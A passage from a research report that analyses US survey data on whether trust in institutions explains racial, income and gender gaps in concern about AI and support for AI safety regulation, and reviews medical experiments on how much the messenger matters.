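*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question because it asked about trust in the institutions that build and regulate AI, and it shows results before and after adding trust. It used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited from online panels between May and July 2023. The survey's methods were preregistered, but the test of trust was not.

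The researchers used seven-point scales to measure support for two policies: slowing AI development through public campaigns and regulation, and banning some kinds of advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans, along with the data centers that could train them. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed for each standard deviation increase in trust. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.

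| One standard deviation more trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI systems, such as chatbots and robots | −0.37 | −0.39 |

Trust in governments and trust in companies have opposite effects on support for slowing AI, which is a problem for any theory based on distrust of institutions in general. If a group trusted both 0.3 standard deviations less than other people do, its distrust of governments would lower its support by 0.07 (0.3 × 0.23) and its distrust of companies would raise it by 0.08 (0.3 × 0.27), so the two effects would almost cancel out.

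The result for governments is less solid than the other two. Two of the three questions behind it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the effect fell to 0.09. Before they controlled for other factors, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, probably because many of them also trusted companies.

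The researchers compared each racial group with Asian Americans, who were the least supportive of both policies. The next table converts their results into points on the seven-point scales, using each group's share of the sample. The last row is the Black figure minus the White figure.

| Difference in support (points) | Slowing AI: before adding trust | Slowing AI: with equal trust | Bans: before adding trust | Bans: with equal trust |
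|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with Asian Americans | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Hispanic compared with Asian Americans | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| White compared with Asian Americans | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Black compared with White Americans | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gaps with Asian Americans shrank by between a third and three-quarters, as the trust explanation predicts. But the sample had only about 70 Asian Americans, and some of the original gaps could have been due to chance. The researchers also added all three kinds of trust at once. Trust in AI systems had the largest effect, and it may be little more than another measure of how much people like AI. If it accounted for most of the shrinkage, the results show that Asian Americans like AI more, which other surveys had already found.

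The small difference in concern between Black and White Americans hardly changed after adjusting for trust. It is too small to be sure it exists, but there is no sign that trust explains it.

Support for a ban also differs from concern, which the survey measured separately with questions about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations. Respondents who trusted AI companies less saw more risk (a correlation of −0.39). The researchers used the risk answers to predict support for regulation, but don't report how those answers differed by race.

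### AI used by doctors

The trust explanation should work best in health care, since the theory came from medicine. In *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,939 adults from a randomly recruited panel in April and May 2025, with extra Black and Hispanic respondents. Everyone imagined being at risk of type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, their doctor used an AI tool to draft a treatment plan and then reviewed it. In the other, they themselves used a chatbot that had access to their health records and blood sugar readings.

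About 47% of respondents were comfortable with the doctor's tool and 39% with the chatbot. Black respondents were as comfortable as White respondents with the chatbot, but their odds of being comfortable with the doctor's tool were only 0.58 times as high. If half of White respondents were comfortable with the tool, about 37% of Black respondents would be.

The researchers then held several other factors equal, including age, education, whether people felt respected when they sought care, and whether they trusted their health system to use AI responsibly. The odds ratio for Black respondents fell from 0.58 to 0.51, which would mean about 34% of Black adults in the same example. The gap didn't shrink, but this doesn't prove that it grew, because odds ratios tend to move further from 1 when a model gains strong predictors.

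Carmona Clavijo and colleagues suggest that well-documented medical distrust may explain Black respondents' discomfort. Their results make that less plausible, unless the distrust concerns something they didn't ask about, such as the judgment of individual doctors or the data behind the tool. For Hispanic respondents, the initial gap was no longer significant in the full model. Trust may have contributed to that change, but so may age or education, because the researchers added them all to the model at the same time.

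An earlier survey from the same research group seems to support the trust explanation more. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that people with high trust in the health care system had about four times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.66 times the odds. When both factors were held equal, Black respondents trusted the system's use of AI no less than White respondents did.

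That result could mean that distrust and discrimination fully explained any racial gap, or that there was no gap to begin with. Nong and Platt don't report the figures that would distinguish the two. Their outcome was itself a form of trust, so a strong link with general trust in the health system was likely.

### Income

Richer people tend to look warier of AI once trust is held equal. In the AIMS survey, higher income went with slightly more support for bans, and the link grew from 0.07 to 0.09 when Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust. Palm and colleagues found that concern rose with income among people with the same education, experience of AI tools and trust in science. In Nong and Platt's survey, people with household incomes above $75,000 had lower odds (odds ratio 0.71) of trusting health systems to use AI responsibly than poorer people with the same general trust in the system.

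The effects are small, and only the AIMS survey shows the figures before and after accounting for trust. Still, the results suggest suppression, meaning that trust hides part of the link between higher income and wariness. Richer people may trust AI and its makers more, which makes them less wary, while something else makes them more wary. That could be their jobs, since well-paid office work is more exposed to AI.

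Trust might still help explain why richer people are more hopeful about AI, the attitude that differs most by income. Palm and colleagues also asked people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether it will be good for things like jobs and health care. Income made no significant difference to either answer among people with the same education, experience of AI tools and trust in science. Trust could be the reason, but so could education or experience, and the researchers don't show whether answers differed by income before they accounted for these factors.

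### Why low trust can coexist with less pessimism about AI

Black Americans were warier than White Americans of the first COVID-19 vaccines, but they are less pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Distrust should make them more pessimistic. Black participants in *From tools to thieves* were also more willing than White participants to adopt AI.

Defenders of the trust explanation can reply that people distrust particular uses of AI. The diabetes survey supports this reply, because the racial gap appeared when a doctor controlled the AI but not when the patient did. The British results on police cameras and chatbots also support it. Other evidence is mixed. Palm and colleagues cite an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which Black respondents were less likely than others to choose AI over a human provider. They also cite a study by Schiff and colleagues in which Black and White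 respondents trusted predictive policing equally, although the reply would lead one to expect a large gap there.

If lower trust in the health system explained why Black patients are less comfortable with a doctor's AI, the gap should have shrunk among people who trust their health system equally, but it didn't.

Black Americans might also discount warnings about AI because they distrust the people giving them. Distrust of scientists is unlikely to explain much, since Black and White adults are about equally confident in them. Distrust of technology executives could still matter. None of the studies here measured trust in the people who warn about AI.

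A third possible explanation is suppression, in which distrust raises Black Americans' concern while something else, perhaps greater hope of getting ahead by using AI, lowers it by more. If distrust added 3 points to the share of Black adults who expect AI to harm society, the 8-point gap with White adults would be 11 points among people with equal trust. White respondents should therefore be more worried than others once researchers hold trust equal, but the two surveys that come closest to testing this didn't find that. White respondents were, if anything, slightly less concerned than others in Palm and colleagues' model and slightly less supportive of restrictions than Black respondents in the AIMS survey. When Palm and colleagues asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which is closer to Pew's question about society, White respondents answered almost exactly like everyone else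 with the same trust. However, that comparison combines Black and Asian respondents, so it could hide a gap between White and Black respondents.

### Which comes first

All of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether distrust makes people worry or worry makes them distrustful. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator, for example, may stop trusting the company that made it.

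Recent changes in opinion suggest that trust in AI isn't a fixed trait. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Memories of mistreatment by institutions probably don't explain this shift, because they don't reverse in two years. People may have changed their minds about AI because of who they saw promoting it, and this may have changed both their trust and their concern.

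The AIMS results also call for caution because they date from 2023. By February 2026, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trust in the government may have a different effect now that different people hold it.

### A study that would settle it

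A stronger study would ask people how much they trust several named institutions, such as AI companies, regulators, the police, their own hospital and the scientists who warn about AI. It would also ask how concerned they are about AI in general, particular uses of it, and advanced AI, then repeat those questions some months later. This would show whether low trust predicts a later rise in concern among people who started out equally worried, though it wouldn't prove that low trust causes the rise.

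The sample would have to be random and much larger than usual. To measure a racial gap to within 3 points, researchers need about 2,100 people from each group, before accounting for weighting. Pew's February survey had 505 Black adults. Income groups would need similar numbers. The researchers should publish every gap before and after adjusting for each kind of trust separately.

Health researchers have a model for testing whether trust accounts for the gaps. *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors* describes a formal mediation test, on 8,500 mostly older Americans, of whether race affects trust in doctors through discrimination in medical settings. About 17% of the Black participants reported such discrimination, compared with 7% of the whole sample. A study of AI could run the same test with trust as the mediator and concern about AI as the outcome.

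The last part would be an experiment that raises trust in a random half of the sample. Researchers could, for example, give that half true information about how an inspector of AI systems has stood up to companies. The information would have to leave out the safety of the AI, because good news about that would reduce concern whether or not trust rose. If trust rose and concern didn't change, distrust would be a poor explanation for the gaps. If concern fell, and most in the groups that had trusted the inspector least, that would be the first direct evidence for this explanation.

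## Whom each group trusts to control AI

Black and White voters in the United States mostly agree that advanced AI needs controlling, but Black voters are much less likely to want the federal government to do it. Greater concern about AI doesn't always come with greater support for AI safety policy (rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI). Women, for example, are far more concerned than men but no more supportive of government safety reviews.

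### Government or companies

The most detailed figures by race come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose June 2026 poll of likely voters included 702 White and 185 Black respondents. *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and a sister organization campaigns for AI legislation. Still, most of AIPI's policy questions gave an argument for each side, and Quinnipiac University, which has no such mission, also found large majorities for regulation in September.

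The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer.

| | White voters | Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 62 | 36 |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 85 | 79 |
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 89 | 79 |
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 84 | 75 |
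| Support a formal safety review before release | 70 | 50 |
| Safety review should be required, not voluntary | 68 | 53 |
| Government should lead on safety standards | 67 | 41 |
| AI companies should lead on safety standards | 20 | 40 |

Among Black voters, 79% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, while 36% were more concerned than excited about AI. So at least 43% wanted Congress to address the risk even though they weren't more concerned than excited. But when AIPI asked who should set safety standards, Black voters split evenly between the government and the companies.

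Some of the drop from 79% to 41% comes from the form of the questions. AIPI asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement that loss of control was a serious risk, with no counterargument, which makes agreement easy. The question about formal review began with the news that White House officials were considering an executive order, followed by the case for checking powerful AI like other products and the case against red tape. In the question about standards, people had to choose between companies, which "understand the technology best", and a government responding to risks to the public.

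The change of format affected White voters less. Their support fell by 15 points between the statement about Congress and the question about formal review, compared with 29 points among Black voters.

The margin of error for the 20-point gap on formal review is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 702 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 185) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points. Weighting probably raises it to about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The same is true of the gaps on government-led and company-led standards. Hispanic voters favored government-led standards by 59% to 33%, but AIPI interviewed only 55 of them, so even before weighting the 59% could be anything from 46% to 72%.

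The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the main report on the poll, concludes that a majority in every party, age group and gender prefers binding oversight. That is too strong, because only 44% of voters under 35 supported formal review. The report also doesn't break down results by race, so it doesn't show that Black voters were evenly divided over who should set the standards.

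### Earlier polls

AIPI had asked some of the same questions in two larger polls. The January poll covered 2,830 likely voters, about 210 of them Black, in ten closely contested House districts (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Crosstabs*, 2026). The February poll covered 3,969 likely voters, about 690 of them Black, in eight states with competitive Senate races (AI Policy Institute, 2026). The table gives White voters' percentages first and Black voters' second.

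| | January, House districts | February, eight states | June, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 68, 62 | 65, 51 | 62, 36 |
| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 83, 76 | 84, 68 | 81, 68 |
| Strong cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | 69, 59 | 74, 57 | 75, 56 |
| Make the federal AI testing office permanent by law | 50, 49 | 49, 39 | 68, 54 |
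| Temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | 63, 67 | 63, 55 | 64, 54 |

The February poll is the best check because it had so many Black respondents, and it shows a gap on every question. The January gaps are smaller. The gap on mandatory standards could be due to chance after weighting, the gap on the testing office is close to zero, and Black voters favored a ban slightly more. All three polls used opt-in panels and each covered different places, so the differences between them don't show that opinion changed.

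Much of the gap between Black and White voters on mandatory standards comes from people who weren't sure. In February, 22% of Black voters and 11% of White voters had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 87% of Black voters and 95% of White voters preferred mandatory standards, which cuts the gap from 16 points to 8. Few voters of either race want no regulation.

It is fairly well established that Black voters support these policies less than White voters do, at least among people on opt-in panels. But the table doesn't cover the choice between government-led and company-led standards, and the 26-point gap on that question comes from a single poll with 185 Black respondents.

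The January poll also had about 250 Hispanic voters, far more than the 55 in June. Among them, 73% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, 10 points lower than among White voters. Bogus respondents, who often claim to be Hispanic, could have caused some of that difference.

### Careless answers, age and lower concern

Random answering is an implausible explanation for Black voters' even split on who should lead. Among people with an opinion, 77% of White voters and 51% of Black voters chose the government. If Black voters who answered sincerely agreed with White voters, more than nine in ten Black respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the 51% figure.

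Careless answering could explain this result if about a third of respondents always chose the first option listed, which was company-led standards on this question. But the same habit would have raised Black voters' support for formal review, because "support" came first in the published answers to that question. Yet their support for it was also 20 points lower than White voters'.

Age is a more likely explanation. Support for formal review was 44% among voters under 35 and 74% among those 65 and over, and the Black voters in the poll were younger than the White voters. If support depended only on age, a rough estimate of each group's ages would put it at 61% among Black voters and 67% among White voters. Age would therefore account for about 6 points of the 20-point gap between the two groups. It would also account for about 6 points of the 26-point gap on government-led standards.

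The age pattern looks unreliable. In the June sample, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But in AIPI's February poll, 57% of voters under 35 were concerned, and in Pew's random sample, young adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The young people in the June sample may have been unusual.

Black voters might also want less regulation because they are less worried. In another poll, which Blue Rose Research conducted in March with 6,594 people, 47% of Black respondents were optimistic about the future development of AI and 33% were pessimistic. White respondents were about evenly divided, both those without a degree (41% to 43%) and graduates (46% to 44%).

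But concern would need a very large effect on support to explain the whole gap on formal review. Black and White voters differed by 26 points in concern and 20 points in support, so concerned voters would have to be 77 points more supportive than other voters (20 / 0.26). Since 56% of all voters were concerned and 65% supported formal review, about 99% of concerned voters would have to support it, compared with only 22% of other voters. Lower concern probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

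### Distrust of the Trump administration

A federal safety review would give power to whichever administration is in office, and 88% of Black voters in the June poll disapproved of President Trump. Many of them could reasonably want AI regulated, but not by this administration.

Democrats, however, disapproved of Trump even more (94%), and 70% of them still wanted to require safety reviews, compared with 53% of Black voters. These figures understate the gap between Black voters and other Democrats, because 23% of the Democrats in the poll were Black. If Black Democrats answered like Black voters in general, about 75% of other Democrats wanted required reviews ((70 − 0.23 × 53) / 0.77), 22 points more than Black voters, even though the two groups disapproved of Trump about equally.

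Comparing proposals is another way to test whether distrust of the administration is the cause. If it is, Black voters should object most to proposals that rely on the executive branch and least to those that rely on Congress or other countries.

| Proposal in the June poll | White voters: support, oppose | Black voters: support, oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government tests advanced models with AI companies | 61, 22 | 51, 32 |
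| An executive order creates a formal safety review | 70, 16 | 50, 32 |
| Congress requires safety tests before release | 76, 9 | 57, 20 |
| Congress makes the federal AI testing office permanent | 68, 15 | 54, 18 |
| Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies | 74, 10 | 56, 17 |
| The United States sets shared safety standards with other countries | 58, 24 | 38, 37 |

Black voters' opposition fits the prediction fairly well. About a third opposed each of the two proposals that rely on the executive branch, but no more than a fifth opposed the three that went through Congress. White voters' opposition was also lower for the proposals that went through Congress, but the difference was smaller.

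Black voters' support is harder to explain this way. It rose only a little when Congress was in charge, and the gap with White voters stayed between 14 and 19 points. The gap was 18 points for protecting whistleblowers, which gives officials little new power over AI. Distrust of the federal government should therefore matter less for that policy than for a safety review, unless people doubt that officials would act on what whistleblowers report.

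The result on other countries counts against the explanation more clearly. People who distrust the administration might prefer regulation from abroad, and Democrats do. Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. Yet only 38% of Black voters in AIPI's poll supported shared international standards. This result isn't conclusive, because AIPI's question mentioned that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, and the administration would presumably negotiate any agreement. Either could have lowered support.

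Distrust of Trump probably makes some Black voters oppose federal review. It can't be the main reason for the gap unless it affects Black voters much more than other people who dislike the president. Distrust of the federal government that predates Trump could have that effect, as could more favorable views of AI companies. In the Jobs for the Future survey, Black respondents were more likely than others to hope that AI would help their careers. People who hope for this have a reason to hesitate when a question warns that rules might slow innovation.

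AIPI's forced-choice question can't distinguish distrust of government from trust in companies. Someone who rates their trust in government at 2 out of 10 and in companies at 3 will choose company-led standards, and so will someone whose ratings are 7 and 8.

### Education and gender

In the June poll, the difference between concern and policy support is clearer when respondents are divided by gender or education than by race.

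| | Men | Women | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 47 | 65 | 57 | 55 |
| Support a formal safety review | 69 | 61 | 68 | 63 |
| Government should lead on safety standards | 61 | 63 | 68 | 58 |
| AI companies should lead on safety standards | 30 | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Congress should require safety tests | 73 | 70 | 80 | 66 |
| Make the federal AI testing office permanent | 67 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
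| Set shared standards with other countries | 62 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Temporary ban rather than no regulation | 58 | 68 | 63 | 63 |
| Temporary ban rather than mandatory standards | 21 | 21 | 13 | 25 |

Women were 18 points more concerned than men but 8 points less likely to support a formal safety review. The gap in support arose because more women were unsure (20%, twice the share of men). Among people with an opinion, 77% of both sexes supported a review. Women were also much less likely than men to want AI companies in charge of standards, and more likely to prefer a ban to no regulation. Their greater concern seems to make them warier of companies but no more confident in what the government would do.

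Graduates and other voters were about equally concerned, yet graduates were 14 points more likely to support required safety tests and 15 points more likely to support a permanent testing office and international standards. The margin of error for these gaps is about 9 points after weighting. Among people with an opinion, 88% of graduates and 73% of other voters supported the testing office, so differences in how many people were unsure explain little of that gap.

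Voters without degrees were nearly twice as likely as graduates to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards, but only slightly more likely to want company-led standards. AIPI didn't ask people why, but one possible reason is that safety standards work only if officials can judge whether a complicated system is safe. A ban seems to require less of them, although the one AIPI described would also end with someone deciding that the systems were safe.

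### Income

AIPI's tables don't divide voters by income. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, people in the lowest and highest income bands barely differed in their views of AI regulation and AI's leaders. Those questions don't measure whom people trust to control AI, because someone can want the government to do more about AI and still expect it to do that badly.

Poorer voters also don't seem especially suspicious about who will gain from AI. Fox News found that 37% of voters earning less than $50,000 expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 49% of those earning more. These figures give no reason to expect lower- and higher-income voters to disagree about government control as sharply as Black and White voters do, but they don't rule it out.

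### Distrust of companies and of government

Trust in AI companies and trust in government had opposite effects on support for slowing AI in the AIMS study. This could be because people who distrust AI companies have reason to want rules, while people who distrust government have reason to doubt that the rules will work.

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew had found in March 2025 that 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. If both figures held at the same time, at least 21% of Americans would distrust both (74 + 47 − 100). When a poll offers only government-led and company-led standards, these people have to pick an institution they distrust or say they aren't sure.

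Gallup let people choose more than one answer about who should make the rules for AI. Fifty-four percent chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on shared rules, and 16% wanted each company to make its own. Many people, then, accept a role for both government and companies, so the 40% of Black voters who favored company-led standards in AIPI's poll don't necessarily reject federal rules.

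Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, more than wanted the government to write the rules. Black and White adults have about equal confidence in scientists, so testing by experts might divide them less than government-led standards do. But confidence in scientists may not carry over to AI experts, especially if people suspect that companies pay those experts.

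A large share of the public has no settled view of whom to trust. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 30% of respondents trusted the U.S. government more than the AI company Anthropic to judge a model's safety and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Verasight also found that 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

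Democrats and Republicans differ more in their trust in international bodies than in their trust in domestic rules. In May 2026, a Fox News poll found voters almost evenly split between coordinating AI rules with other countries (51%) and having the United States act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. The party gap was only 6 points (55% to 49%) in AIPI's poll, perhaps because its question compared AI standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety.

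### What a change of administration would reveal

If a Democrat became president and AIPI repeated its June questions, it would be easier to tell distrust of the Trump administration from distrust of the federal government. If Black voters' reluctance is mainly about Trump, their support for government-led standards should rise from 41% toward the 67% found among White voters. If their reluctance reflects a longer history with the federal government, that support should barely change. If Black voters trust AI companies more than other groups do, the share preferring company-led standards should stay near 40%.

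Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did in 2025, when a Republican was president, so their trust would probably fall under a Democratic president. National support for federal rules could then stay about the same, with more of it coming from Democrats and less from Republicans.

Another poll the size of AIPI's might not detect the change. With 185 Black respondents in each poll, the margin of error for a shift between two polls is about 10 points before weighting and 14 after. Detecting a 5-point shift would take about 770 Black respondents in each poll, even before weighting.

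A survey experiment could test whether distrust of Trump explains the gap before the next election. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the current administration would run the safety reviews, and the other half that the reviews would begin under the next president. If Black voters' support were no higher in the second group, distrust of Trump would be an unlikely explanation.

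## Do the messenger and the message change who is concerned?

Changing who gives a warning about AI, or what it is about, may not be an easy way to reach groups that are less concerned. In medicine, giving Black patients a Black doctor had a large effect when the two met in person, but matching by race in online videos did little. The main experiments on AI have compared messages rather than messengers. They suggest that people find jobs and children more compelling subjects than extinction, and that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about present harms.

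### Who speaks for AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety think its warnings don't reach many people because most of those giving them are White, male and highly educated. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that men outnumbered women by about nine to one among about 125 people who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The ratio seemed closer to five to one among people who had recently entered the field.

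The evidence on race is less direct. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of effective altruism, a charitable movement that has provided much of the money and staff for AI safety, 69% of respondents were men and 75% were White. But many effective altruists work on other causes, and both surveys relied on volunteers. Neither survey shows who the public hears from, which may be mostly a few well-known scientists and executives.

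It is harder to show that this narrowness limits the field's reach. If people mainly listened to others like themselves, White people, graduates and men should be the most worried about AI. White adults and graduates are more worried on some questions, but men are less worried than women on most of them, even though the field is most lopsided by gender. Rethink Priorities' surveys also found that women supported regulating and pausing AI more than men did. Women might be even more concerned if they heard more warnings from women, but the survey results provide no evidence of this.

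Rethink Priorities also asked people why they disagreed with a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% of respondents disagreed. Staff sorted the explanations into themes, and some people mentioned more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
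|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22 |
| People will keep AI under control | 9 |
| AI has benefits | 9 |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3 |

None of these themes concerns who signed the statement. This is only weak evidence that the messenger doesn't matter, because the statement's text doesn't name its signatories and people often can't tell what shaped their opinions. The most common objection, that other problems matter more, may partly reflect the wording, since the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many who objected named climate change as more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% to 28%).

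### Black doctors and Black patients in Oakland

Medical researchers have gone further by randomly varying the messenger. The best-known of these trials ran in Oakland, California, in 2017 and 2018. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited 1,374 men, mostly in Black barbershops, and gave them coupons for a free health screening. About half came to the clinic, and 637 Black men completed the study.

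Each man sat alone with a tablet that showed the name and photograph of his randomly assigned doctor. He chose which tests he wanted, then met the doctor and could change his mind. Six of the doctors were Black and eight were White or Asian American. They knew that the study aimed to increase preventive care among Black men, but nobody told them that it compared doctors by race.

The photograph made no detectable difference. Before the meeting, men with Black doctors and men with non-Black doctors chose about the same tests. The table shows what they chose afterward.

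| Service | Accepted with a non-Black doctor (%) | Increase with a Black doctor (points) | Chance of so large a difference if race didn't matter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure check | 72 | 11 | 25 |
| Body mass index | 60 | 16 | 22 |
| Diabetes test | 42 | 20 | 4 |
| Cholesterol test | 36 | 26 | 2 |
| Flu shot | 18 | 10 | 5 |

The 18% for flu shots covers men who weren't offered money to have one. Others could earn $5 or $10.

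With only 14 doctors, a few persuasive individuals could have produced these results, and the last column takes that into account. Alsan and colleagues recalculated the difference for all 3,003 ways to pick six doctors out of the 14 and counted how often it was at least as large as the real one. For cholesterol tests, about 2% of the combinations produced a difference that large. The results for the two simplest checks could easily be chance, but those for services that involved a needle or a finger prick probably aren't.

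Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the effect. Patients with Black doctors were about 10 percentage points more likely to bring up other health issues, and this difference was largest among men who accepted a blood test or a shot. In a separate survey of 1,490 men, Black respondents chose a Black doctor about half the time when asked who was most qualified, but nearly 65% of the time when asked who would understand their concerns. White respondents showed a similar preference for White doctors.

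The Black doctors don't seem to have been better at persuading people in general. Patients rated both sets of doctors equally highly, and the results held when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. A dozen patients who weren't Black also came to the clinic, and they were less likely to accept blood tests and shots from the Black doctors than from the others, though twelve people are too few to settle the question.

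The Oakland study's results for the photograph matter as much for AI as its results for the meeting, because an advertisement or expert panel featuring more Black people resembles the photograph. If the study is a guide, the benefit comes when people can talk to the messenger, ask questions and raise their own worries.

### Pharmacists in Los Angeles barbershops

Barbershop trials are often cited as proof that trusted local people can change behavior. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure at 52 Black-owned shops in Los Angeles County. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who prescribed medication in the shop. In the others, they encouraged customers to live more healthily and see a doctor.

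After six months, systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, had fallen by 27.0 points with the pharmacists and 9.3 points without them. After adjustment for differences between the men, the pharmacists lowered it by an extra 21.6 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The target was reached by 64% of their patients and 12% of the other men. According to *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants*, the benefit lasted for at least a year.

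Barbers in both groups urged customers to look after their blood pressure, so trust in the barber can't by itself explain the difference. The pharmacists made treatment much easier to get. They saw each man about seven times in six months and paid him $25 per visit toward drugs and travel. The share of men taking blood pressure medication rose from 55% to 100% with the pharmacists, but only from 53% to 63% without them. Forty percent of the men who saw pharmacists had no doctor who could sign the treatment agreement, so "see your doctor" would have been hard advice for them to follow.

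In an earlier trial that Victor and colleagues describe, barbers measured blood pressure and urged men with high readings to see a doctor. The barbers' efforts lowered pressure by only 2.5 points more than handing out pamphlets did. *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes*, a research review, reports a similar pattern within one barber program, where men whose barbers referred them to a blood pressure specialist improved, but men referred to an ordinary primary care doctor didn't.

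Trust may still have contributed. *Pharmacists delivering hypertension care services*, which combines 95 trials, found that help from pharmacists lowered systolic pressure by an average of 5.3 points, about a quarter of the effect in the barbershops. The barbers' endorsement may have made men more willing to see the pharmacists and take the drugs. But the barbershop program was also convenient and unusually intensive, and the men started with very high blood pressure. To measure trust separately, researchers would have to offer the same pharmacists and visits in an equally convenient place, without a barber's recommendation.

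### Videos about COVID-19 and flu shots

Most political messages reach people through screens, so video experiments are a closer guide to AI campaigns than experiments with clinic visits. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) showed online videos to 18,223 Black and White adults without college degrees. Some saw doctors explaining COVID-19, and others saw doctors discussing subjects such as sleep and sugar.

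The COVID-19 videos helped a little. The average number of mistakes on a 10-point knowledge test fell from 2.4 to 2.1, and the price people would pay for good masks rose by 50 cents, to $14.58. The researchers also tried three ways of making the videos more relevant to Black viewers: using a Black doctor, adding a medical association's statement against racism, and mentioning that Black Americans were more likely to die of the disease. None of them consistently improved knowledge or behavior in either group, but together they increased how much people wanted to give to a charity for Black communities.

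A message that helps everyone can also widen the gap between groups. Black viewers' mistakes fell from 3.2 to 3.0, while White viewers' fell from 1.7 to 1.3, so the gap grew slightly. If a warning about AI had a similar effect, concern would rise overall, but the gap between groups would not shrink.

A later experiment suggests that sharing a viewer's race matters less than seeming like an ordinary person. For *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (Alsan and Eichmeyer, 2024), actors recorded 40-second videos about flu shots, wearing either a doctor's white coat or a plain white shirt. The 2,893 viewers were Black and White men without college degrees who hadn't had that season's shot.

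Black men rated the message more highly when a Black "doctor" gave it than when a White one did, but they were not significantly more likely to get the shot. A White "doctor" who acknowledged that the medical community may have broken people's trust improved ratings by about as much, again without a significant effect on vaccination. Viewers considered the same actors much less qualified in a plain shirt than in a doctor's coat, but viewers who saw the plain shirt were 9 points more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine and 15 points more likely to report later that someone in their household had gotten a flu shot. The flu-shot result is less reliable because many people didn't complete the later survey.

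The best messenger also depended on how reluctant people were. Black experts and acknowledgments of past wrongs made men who had been vaccinated in the past two years more willing to get vaccinated. Ordinary people had the largest effect on men who had never had a flu shot. If the same is true of messages about AI risk, a respected scientist may mainly persuade people who already listen to scientists.

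Other results on acknowledging past mistreatment are more encouraging. *Interventions employed to address vaccine hesitancy among Black populations* describes a study by Dhanani and colleagues in which Black participants were less hesitant after a message that acknowledged unethical research on Black Americans and explained current safeguards. Messages that only described the vaccine's safety did not have this effect. The mention of safeguards may have made the difference, because an apology alone doesn't show that anything has changed.

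### Which AI warnings people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of AI messages. In October 2025, the study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

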